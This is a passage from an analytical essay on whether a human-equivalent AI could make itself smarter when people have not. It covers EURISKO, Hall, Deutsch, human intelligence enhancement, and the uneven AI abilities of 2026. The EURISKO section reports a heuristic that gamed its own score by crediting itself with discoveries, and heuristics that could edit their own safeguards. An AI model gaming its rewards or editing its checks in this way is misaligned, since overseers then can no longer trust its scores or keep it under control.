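After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67%, and it will do well on a coin with any fixed bias. A person is more general and would also notice if heads and tails alternated. The theorem averages over worlds without patterns, where none of these predictors can beat chance, but our world has patterns. So generality comes in degrees, and the theorem doesn't show that people are as general as possible. It also applies to both people and machines, so it doesn't separate them.

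If civilisation improves itself recursively, as Chollet and Chiang both think, then step 2 of the objection is in some doubt, because people have made themselves smarter, though collectively and without altering their brains. Chollet believes that the resulting progress has been roughly linear and that better brains will not change this. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy as a clear counterexample to linear progress.

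### The "bootstrap fallacy" and the programs that ran out of steam

The history of AI also supports the objection. Many people in AI and cognitive science came to believe that no machine can improve itself without limit, and Hall reports that the opposite view became known as the "bootstrap fallacy". The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, had listed self-improvement among seven aspects of AI to study. Researchers spent the next half century trying to build self-improving systems, but every one stopped at a disappointingly low level. Systems that learned from experience could do so only within the area their designers had set, and the more general ones "learned" only when someone programmed them.

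Hall sets out two further arguments for the same view. The first is that every known animal has a ceiling on what it can learn. Chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, and people too learn rapidly in childhood and then slow down. The second is that any learner needs a built-in bias, a tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow to be useful. Hall ultimately rejects the general conclusion. "Fallacy" is too strong a word, because a long run of failures may be a reason for pessimism but isn't a logical error.

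Applying a skill to itself doesn't necessarily improve the skill. Chiang's example of a machine that can improve itself only up to a limit is the compiler, which Yudkowsky also used. A compiler run on itself becomes faster, but it still produces the same translations, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

The two programs people mention most often in this context are Lenat's EURISKO and its predecessor, AM. Hall finds this ironic, because they came closer than any others to the kind of learning everyone wanted.

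AM, a program from 1976, searched for interesting mathematics. It started with some basic concepts of set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for proposing new concepts and deciding which to pursue. AM defined each concept with a short program in the language Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it, and it created new concepts by editing these programs. For instance, the definition of a set of sets checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists, for which AM could then seek examples and patterns.

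AM got as far as arithmetic this way. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* attaches little significance to this, because AM already had the concept of a collection that can contain the same thing twice, which is the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum. Lenat also came to see the program's success as something of a fluke. AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that such programs often correspond to useful mathematical ideas. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to code of that length rarely produced anything worthwhile. AM needed new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up, and Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* identifies its failure to discover them as its ultimate limitation. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) notes that "no generation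 of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

The obvious remedy was to let the program discover heuristics as well. In EURISKO, a heuristic is a concept like any other, so the program can apply its heuristics to one another. At first the results were terrible, because the code for a single heuristic could run to pages. Over six years Lenat broke this code into small labelled pieces, reducing their average length from 60 lines to 3, and the program's edits to its heuristics then began to work. EURISKO eventually learned to add new kinds of label itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

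In the war game Traveller, players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computer time to simulate battles and turned the results into rules for designing ships. It won the 1981 tournament with 96 ships, when most entrants brought about 20. It was very good at finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. It won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat, who did his weeding about every twelve hours, gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

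EURISKO's results were weaker in other fields. After about 500 hours on mathematics, it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat gave EURISKO access to its own control code so that it could make meaningful changes to it. According to Lenat, this "has always resulted in bugs", partly because EURISKO was not good enough at programming. Smaller changes to its own functions were mostly useless or harmful, with an occasional improvement. One heuristic quickly earned a score of 999, almost the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could have edited any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally had to put a small part of the program out of their reach. Another heuristic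 recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had made, and it was among the first that EURISKO eliminated.

Neither program was nearly as intelligent as a person, so their stalling is weak evidence about a human-equivalent AI. Lenat later argued in *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) that learning programs stall because they start with too little knowledge. He said most learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so those who know more learn faster. If he is right, a program that started with as much knowledge as an AI researcher might not stall at the same point. Hall's 2007 judgment that automatic programming was among the most poorly developed parts of AI is also no longer true.

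### Lacking the intelligence and lacking the means

To make itself smarter, a mind presumably needs enough intelligence to find an improvement and some means of carrying it out. Write $I$ for having the intelligence, $M$ for having the means and $S$ for succeeding. If the two together are sufficient, then

$$(I \land M) \Rightarrow S.$$

People have not made themselves smarter, so they lack the intelligence ($I$) or the means ($M$), and we can't tell which from the failure alone. The parity objection is correct that intelligence without means is not enough. But to predict that a human-equivalent AI will stall, we must also assume that people lack the intelligence or that the AI will lack the means too.

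| | Intelligence of a human AI researcher | Means of changing its own mind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | No | Yes | Some useful changes, then none |
| People | Yes | Very limited | Brains much as they were |
| Human-equivalent AI | Yes | Probably | Not yet known |

Researchers can't improve their own brains, but they have spent decades improving artificial neural networks, which they can inspect, edit and retrain. So far these networks have been below human intelligence in at least some respects, so this doesn't prove that researchers could improve a mind equal to their own. It does suggest that access to a mind's workings makes a great deal of difference.

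A defender of the objection could point to teaching, since it gives people a means of improving minds. Teachers have taught other people, including future teachers, for thousands of years without causing an intelligence explosion. The "superteacher" parody that Chalmers heard at Berkeley relies on this fact. He suggests that the brain's capacity limits what teaching can achieve. On that explanation, people still lack the necessary means, because a teacher can change what a pupil knows but can't give the pupil a larger memory. His other suggestions are more of a problem for the bootstrap argument. If teaching fails to explode because nobody knows how to extend its methods, or because better teachers don't produce proportionately better pupils, then a means of improvement is not enough unless it keeps producing further gains.

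The defender could also reply that the means are themselves a product of intelligence. A smarter species would have invented tools for rewiring neurons by now, so our lack of them is a sign that we aren't smart enough. This may well be true of people, but the machine doesn't need to invent the tools. Its makers wrote its code, trained it and built the computers it runs on, and they could give it access to all of these on its first day. If that access is the difference that matters, then equally intelligent people with the same access to their own brains should be able to do as well as the machine.

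## The view that people can improve themselves as well

Someone who is confident that a human-equivalent AI could make itself smarter can reverse the parity objection and argue that people, being equally capable, could do the same. AI might still overtake us for a while, but we could catch up.

The symmetry between people and a human-equivalent AI doesn't settle whether both can improve themselves or neither can, so this view needs independent support. Its defenders offer theoretical arguments that human minds have no upper limit. There is also a fair amount of evidence on how much people's abilities have changed, but the changes are much less dramatic than the theory suggests.

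### Hall's argument that people have no ceiling

In the theory of computation, a universal computer, which can be quite a simple machine, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hall asks whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability from which a system can improve itself without limit, and he calls this universality. Chimpanzees are clearly below it. If people are above it, no machine could surpass us in the way that we surpass chimpanzees.

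Hall first argues that such a level could exist. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proved that an idealised method of prediction will find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He also points to evolution, which faces the same difficulty as Lenat's program AM: the more it builds, the more possibilities it has to search. This should have stopped evolution at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable, and that programmers might be able to copy it. Both arguments are only suggestive, because an approximation can keep getting better and still be too slow to use, and evolution had billions of years.

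Hall compares us with our relatives to show that people have reached this level. Chimpanzees have nearly the same genes as we do, but about as many humans are born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees alive. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, yet their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of our arrival in Europe. Hall thinks only a difference in kind can explain such different results, and that an unlimited ability to learn would explain them. But a small advantage in passing on knowledge might also explain them, because it would add up over thousands of generations.

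Hall finds the argument from science most compelling. A single scientist has a slow memory and a limited lifespan, and may get stuck on a wrong idea. The scientific community outlives its members, and sooner or later someone like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, challenges what everyone else believes. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. He also uses this to answer the argument that every learner needs a built-in bias, since a community can try many biases and keep the ones that work. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them and have it do science, so human-level intelligence can achieve universality after all if there is enough of it.

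I think this shows less than it seems to. Science has learned a great deal without scientists' brains getting any better, so its record is mainly one of growing knowledge. Hall could reply that the learner is the scientific community, which has improved its own methods by adding printing, statistics and computers. That reply is fair, and it fits Chiang's view that civilisations improve themselves recursively, but it supports self-improvement for humanity as a whole, not for any particular person.

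Hall suspects that the average person is just below universality. He says a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 260 scores that high. He suggests that a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, so we shouldn't take these numbers too seriously.

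If human intelligence is universal, people could in theory understand anything that any other universal learner can, "given world enough and time". Machines might be faster and have larger memories, but they would differ from us only in quantity. Hall finds this heartening, though it is less so if machines need a week for something that would take us a thousand years.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

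The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. He is talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can create explanations as people do, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. His argument is short:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate the computations of any other.
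3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. So people can think anything that an AGI can, except where they lack the speed or memory.
5. Technology can make up any difference in speed and memory.

Deutsch also has an answer to the parity objection. For hundreds of thousands of years, our ancestors could create explanations, yet almost nothing changed within a typical lifetime. He blames cultures that punished novelty so thoroughly that children grew up unable to imagine improvement. Even if he is wrong about the cause, people with much the same brains have progressed at very different rates, so a long period without progress is weak evidence that a mind has reached its limit.

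One objection is that some ideas might need special equipment that our brains lack. Apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and the astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may be things that we can't understand either. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* describes Rees challenging Deutsch's optimism at a meeting in Switzerland. Deutsch responds that any special part of a brain communicates with the rest through electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so we could add whatever was missing. *The end of science?* (2020) argues that people can also combine external aids to thought in an open-ended way, so anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond us should have to show that no combination would help.

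In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how this fits with the differences between people. He said that over a fifth of American adults fall in the lowest level of a literacy survey and can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn to. He said they lack "software", meaning knowledge and interests that their upbringing never gave them. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families still have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding, without realising it, to some trait that the twins share. That is possible, but the trait would have to affect many different families in the same way, and every researcher who looked for it would have to have missed it.

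Patel's examples weaken the claim that nearly all differences between people are software, but they don't refute the five-step argument, which allows for better hardware. The best reply to that argument is that emulating a thought isn't the same as understanding it. One contributor to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines his kindergarten self learning to manipulate logical symbols. The child could perform any computation but would have no idea why he was doing it.

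Speed makes this worse. If an AI performs $10^{15}$ operations a second and you work through the same operations with pencil and paper, one per second, you would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its thinking. At the end, the AI would understand the result and you might not. niplav (2024), a blogger, adds that a human being has finite memory and so isn't strictly a universal computer. A person with unlimited pens and paper could run any program, but so could a tulip under sufficiently contrived circumstances. On this view, generality is a matter of degree.

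So everything depends on step 5. Deutsch says that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. We may eventually be able to, but a faster chip doesn't make neurons faster, and Patel doubts that anyone can easily expand a brain's speed and memory. If AGI arrives decades before a way of connecting it to our brains, people will be behind for those decades, even if they are universal in principle.

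### Would people become superintelligent anyway?

Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, agrees with Chalmers that we should expect vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but he doesn't think we need a special argument about self-improving machines to reach that conclusion. IQ scores in rich countries had been rising by about three points a decade, and humanity's collective abilities had grown far more. For many mental tasks, he says, our civilisation is already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. If the trend continues, it will lead to superintelligence.

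Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. Three points a decade makes

$$3 \times 30 = 90 \text{ points in } 300 \text{ years}.$$

An average person would then score 190 on today's tests, about the same as the most gifted people alive now. Chalmers counts this as AI+ at best, far short of the human-to-mouse gap that defines AI++. Culture and the economy may be more powerful than rising test scores, but by Hanson's own account they took 100,000 years to produce an increase of that size.

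Chalmers also says that Hanson gave no argument for expecting the same increase within centuries. That seems slightly unfair, since Hanson did extrapolate from earlier accelerations. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. If there is another jump of similar size, Hanson expects it within a century or so, and it would cut the doubling time to a few months. But two earlier jumps are not much to extrapolate from.

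I think Chalmers has the better argument about IQ, and the exchange is less conclusive about civilisation as a whole. But Hanson's version gives little support to parity, because he expects machines to improve faster than human biology. Civilisation could then become superintelligent while its human members fell further behind its machines.

### Rising IQ scores, schooling, training and drugs

The rise in IQ scores that Hanson relied on is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people from 31 countries. Scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, with larger gains on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems (4.1 points a decade) than on tests of acquired knowledge (2.1 points). The rise had slowed in recent decades.

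At that rate, people a century ago would score about 72 on today's tests, near the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. They weren't all disabled, so the tests must measure more than general intelligence. Flynn attributes the gains to people learning to think more abstractly. Bayesian Investor Blog (2012) connects this with Deutsch, because we would expect abstract thought to spread if people were getting better at using a universal mind. On that reading, the gains are real but come from a change that a population can make only once.

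In some countries the rise has reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied the test scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose at first, then fell for men born after the mid-1970s. The same pattern appeared between brothers, so it can't be due to less intelligent parents having more children. Researchers have found declines in Denmark and Finland as well. Given these declines, Chalmers's figure of 90 points already seems high.

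The best evidence that we can deliberately raise intelligence comes from schooling. People who stay in school longer tend to have been brighter to begin with, so researchers need some way of separating cause from effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, with three kinds of study:

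| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Comparing people who had the same test scores earlier in life | 1.2 points |
| Using changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer | 2.1 points |
| Comparing children just either side of the cut-off age for starting school | 5.2 points |

The overall average gain was about 3.4 points for each extra year of school, and it seemed to last into old age. This is a decent gain, but we can't repeat it indefinitely. Nobody knows whether the tenth extra year adds as much as the first, and in rich countries most people already spend over a decade in school. It is also unclear how much of the gain is in general intelligence and how much is in the particular skills the tests use.

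Attempts at quicker improvement have mostly disappointed. In *Putting brain training to the test*, Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people practise mental tasks online for six weeks. The participants got better at the tasks they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. This is a bit like AM and EURISKO, whose improvement also stayed within the area where it began.

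Stimulants act within hours, but they don't improve thinking in the way users hope. In *Not so smart?*, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers a placebo, methylphenidate, modafinil and dextroamphetamine, each on a different day. Each time, the volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack, a problem that is also hard for computers. On the drugs, they tried harder and for longer, but their moves were less effective. Those who did best on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Stimulants may well help a tired or inattentive person, but the study is poor evidence that they would make a good researcher better.

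### Selecting and editing genes

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score.

We can work out roughly how much this helps. Let $e_n$ be how far the best of $n$ random draws exceeds the average, in standard deviations, and let $r^2$ be the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. Siblings have only about half as much genetic variation between them as unrelated people do, so the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is about

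$$e_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}.$$

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2014) gives estimates that correspond to a score explaining half the variation, which is close to the most such a score could explain. The right-hand column shows the same formula's results for a score that explains only 5%.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 50% | Gain if the score explains 5% |
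|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, so a more accurate genetic score would help much more than extra embryos. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a realistic gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. They also studied large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

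Companies now sell embryo screening for IQ. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the American start-up Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, and told customers that choosing the best of ten would gain more than six IQ points. By the formula above, a gain that large requires a score that explains about 14% of the variation, which is optimistic but no longer absurd. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics began offering embryo reports that include IQ for about $6,000. The children are too young for anyone to check the predictions.

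Much larger gains would need repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered turning stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combining these to make new embryos, and selecting again. Each generation would take months in a laboratory instead of decades. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos each time would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten, with diminishing returns. That would be well outside the human range, where nobody knows whether the scores would still predict anything. By late 2025 nobody had made usable human eggs or sperm from stem cells.

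Editing an embryo's genes directly would avoid waiting for a lucky combination, but no single gene determines intelligence. James Lee and colleagues (2018) studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants associated with how long people stay in education. A typical variant corresponded to a difference of less than two weeks of schooling. A useful increase would therefore take hundreds of accurate edits, and researchers would first have to work out which variants cause the difference and which are merely near others that do.

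In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. He went to prison for the experiment. Commercial interest has since returned. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, with backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company says it aims to prevent hereditary disease.

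Gene editing after birth has progressed further as medicine than as enhancement. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor designed for his rare mutation, which they delivered to his liver. Getting hundreds of edits into billions of neurons is much harder, and many of the edits may come too late if the variants act while the brain is developing. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page from If Anyone Builds It for people who might work on enhancement, lists an analysis by Denecke and Korpan (2023) arguing that adults might raise their intelligence this way, but this remains a proposal.

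### Brain implants and better tools

Brain implants are the closest thing to what Deutsch has in mind, since they connect a brain to a computer. So far they mainly restore lost abilities. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Francis Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly turn her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, which was a record but still well below the rate of ordinary conversation, about 160 words a minute. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people had its device, which lets people with paralysis control a computer by thought.

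Brain implants might also be able to improve memory. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded the brain activity that went with successful memories, then played similar patterns back while the patients were learning something new, which improved recall by about 35%. But many of these patients already had poor memories, and remembering pictures better is very different from thinking better. Healthy people can also already take in information from computers quickly through their eyes.

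External tools can change how people think. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, an idea that shaped much of modern computing. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) applies this idea to machine learning. One example is a font design tool built on a model trained on over 50,000 fonts. The model learned to describe each character with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels, and users can adjust those numbers to make a font bolder or more slanted. It also learned some techniques used by professional designers, such as keeping the hole in a capital A open as the strokes thicken. The hope is that users will absorb operations like these and start to think with them, as people do with written numbers.

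Tools probably have the best record of any kind of enhancement, if we count writing and arithmetic. But they are awkward evidence for parity with AI, because as a tool improves, it does more of the thinking, and at some point it becomes odd to say that the person has become smarter.

### How much people could gain, and by when

The evidence shows that people can raise measured intelligence, but slowly. Schooling adds a few IQ points per year of study. Selecting an embryo adds perhaps two to six points, if the genetic scores predict intelligence as well as claimed, and the embryo then takes about 25 years to become an adult with a degree. Populations gained nearly 30 points over a century, from causes that nobody fully controls and that have stopped operating in some places. Nobody has shown a way to make a healthy adult 15 points more intelligent, let alone to do so repeatedly.

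Evolution may be part of the reason. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes Algernon's law, the principle that if a simple change to the brain would have made people smarter without any disadvantage, evolution would probably have made it already. The remaining changes must either have some disadvantage or have been out of evolution's reach. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a pill that is supposed to raise intelligence, but it doesn't rule out improvement. People can select more strongly than nature did, and they can use materials and technology that nature never had, such as metal and radio. Some changes whose drawbacks were too great for our ancestors may also be acceptable now. For example, a brain that needs more food is hardly a problem for people who have plenty to eat.

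Small average gains also have large effects at the extremes. If everyone gained five IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above Hall's threshold of 140 would rise from about one in 260 to about one in 100. Humanity would have more than twice as many potential research scientists, even if none were smarter than the best scientists today. This is fairly close to Hall's picture of a community that improves itself.

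Advocates of enhancement want more than this. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, nominally an IQ of 205, which no method on sale comes close to achieving. If IQ followed a normal distribution that far out, about one person in 780 billion would be that intelligent by chance, and 780 billion is several times the number of people who have ever lived.

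### Making people smarter first, as a response to AI risk

Some people who fear superintelligent AI think we should make humans smarter before building it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why. They think the alignment problem, making sure that a superintelligence wants what we want, is solvable but too hard for today's researchers. They don't think we should ask an AI to solve it, because an AI smart enough to succeed would also be smart enough to be dangerous, and we couldn't check its answer. Smarter people would have ordinary human motives, and we have some experience of telling which people are kind.

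Yudkowsky and Soares want people only one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann. They care most that such people might know when they were wrong. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Most sciences can recover from mistakes like this, but the two believe that the first mistake with superintelligence would be the last. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that smarter people might also design better treaties and institutions. And if they sped up medicine and science, there would be less reason to rush to build superhuman AI.

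Cleverer people might not be more careful, but *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, argues that they would reduce the risk of catastrophe on balance. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if our present intelligence were exactly the safest level, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. This argument applies the reversal test, which Bostrom proposed for spotting bias in favour of the status quo.

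I'm not convinced by the first step. A less intelligent humanity might never have been able to build dangerous AI, just as chimpanzees can't. Smarter people would be better at alignment, but they would also be better at making AI more powerful, which currently pays much better. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists reasons why enhancement might make things worse. Its author supports enhancement but admits that some of these reasons make him hesitate. The argument works better if advanced AI is already banned, because then the people made smarter couldn't simply take jobs at AI companies.

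Enhancement also raises ethical problems. An embryo can't consent, and mistakes in editing could pass to later generations. *New cause area*, a forum post in favour of enhancement, warns of unbridgeable inequality unless the technology is available to everyone, which would be difficult at a price of $50,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably worry about a power grab by a small group of enhanced researchers. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. That would help, but designing institutions to control people much cleverer than oneself is a smaller version of the problem the enhanced researchers were meant to solve.

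The most serious objection is that enhancement is too slow. A child born in 2027 from a carefully selected embryo would finish a doctorate in about 2054. *Biological superintelligence*, another forum discussion, says that altering embryos would probably take too long to help before AGI arrives, and that altering adults would be harder and achieve less. Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree. *If Anyone Builds It* describes enhancement as something to do after frontier AI development is halted, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem and couldn't win a race.

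## Whether an AI must pass through a point of exact human equivalence

The puzzle starts from the claim that an AI rising from below its makers' level to above it must equal them at some moment. This seems obvious, just as a girl who used to be shorter than her mother and is now taller was once exactly her mother's height. The principle behind this is the intermediate value theorem. If $f$ is a continuous function of time, and $f(a) < 100 < f(b)$, then $f(c) = 100$ at some moment $c$ between $a$ and $b$.

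The theorem works for height because height is a single number and children don't grow in jumps. For it to show that an AI must pass through a human researcher's score of 100, the AI's intelligence would also have to be a single number and rise without jumps. The choice of scale makes no difference. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence logarithmically, but the AI would match the researcher at the same moment on either scale.

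AI doesn't clearly meet either condition. The jumps turn out to matter much less than the lack of a single number.

### New models arrive in steps

The AI that people use improves in steps, as companies release new models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the highest score was 169, shared by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. If a human researcher would have scored 171, the best AI went from scoring below her to scoring above her, and no record-holder ever equalled her.

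This doesn't get rid of the puzzle. Training changes a model in many small steps, so a model that finishes at 174 was presumably close to 171 at some point. But nobody asked the partly trained version to improve itself. The rest of the training run took it past 171 by a method that people had chosen.

Even if AI jumped a few points and skipped exact human equivalence, that would barely weaken the parity objection. If a mind that scores 100 can't make itself smarter, it would be surprising if one that scores 103 could. To avoid the objection this way, AI would have to go from clearly below its makers to clearly above them in one generation.

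### Three abilities and three dates

A single IQ score is useful for people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. If they don't, we need a separate score for each ability, and the intermediate value theorem no longer guarantees a moment when a machine equals people on all of them. The machine could pass people on some abilities while still behind on others, and end up ahead on every one without ever having matched people on all of them at once.

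Suppose that three abilities matter, that a human researcher scores 100 on each, and that an AI gains 20 points a year on all of them:

| Year | Recall | Mathematics | Judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 130 | 110 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 | 80 | 120 |
| 4 | 170 | 150 | 100 | 140 |

The AI reaches 100 in recall after six months, in mathematics after a year and a half, and in judgement after four years. It never equals the researcher on all three at once, because its recall, unlike hers, is always 70 points ahead of its judgement.

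Its average reaches 100 after two years, but nobody would mistake the result for a human mind. The date also depends on how we take the average. If judgement counts for half of the total, the AI's score after $t$ years is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(90 + 20t) + \tfrac{1}{4}(70 + 20t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 20t) = 50 + 20t,$$

which reaches 100 after two and a half years. If the AI has to be at least as good as the researcher at everything, it takes four. By choosing suitable weights, we could put "human level" at almost any date between six months and four years.

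This is a problem for the second step of the puzzle, which is that the AI at the point of equality has its makers' abilities and no others. In the example, there is no such point. For three and a half years the AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, and when its judgement reaches the human level, its recall is 170. No person has ever had that combination of abilities, so people's failure to redesign their own minds is weaker evidence about what this AI could do.

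The example relies on the gaps being large. If the AI's judgement improved faster than its recall, the three dates might be only weeks apart. The AI would then come close enough to human equivalence for the puzzle to arise again, even if it never matched people exactly. How uneven a real AI would be is an empirical question.

### The uneven abilities of late 2026

The AI of late 2026 is very uneven. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The Euronews headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) is only a slight exaggeration.

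*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed. OpenAI had already released a solution in September to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

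The same proof also shows how uneven these abilities are. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran to over 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A human who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could presumably explain roughly how the proof worked.

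Whether an AI has caught up with people on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, can depend on the software around the model. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

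The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best AI still falls short on most projects, but each project is judged against a specialist's work, and a single freelancer would probably also fail most of the projects outside her own trade.

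Epoch AI judges models by the standard it applies to its own staff. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help. None could reliably do the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index, so a single number can hide a large difference even between two machines.

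Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model's percentage score is the share of requirements its work met, and that the models may be meeting the easier ones. A score of 82% therefore doesn't mean that a model is most of the way to replacing an employee. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had handed it in.

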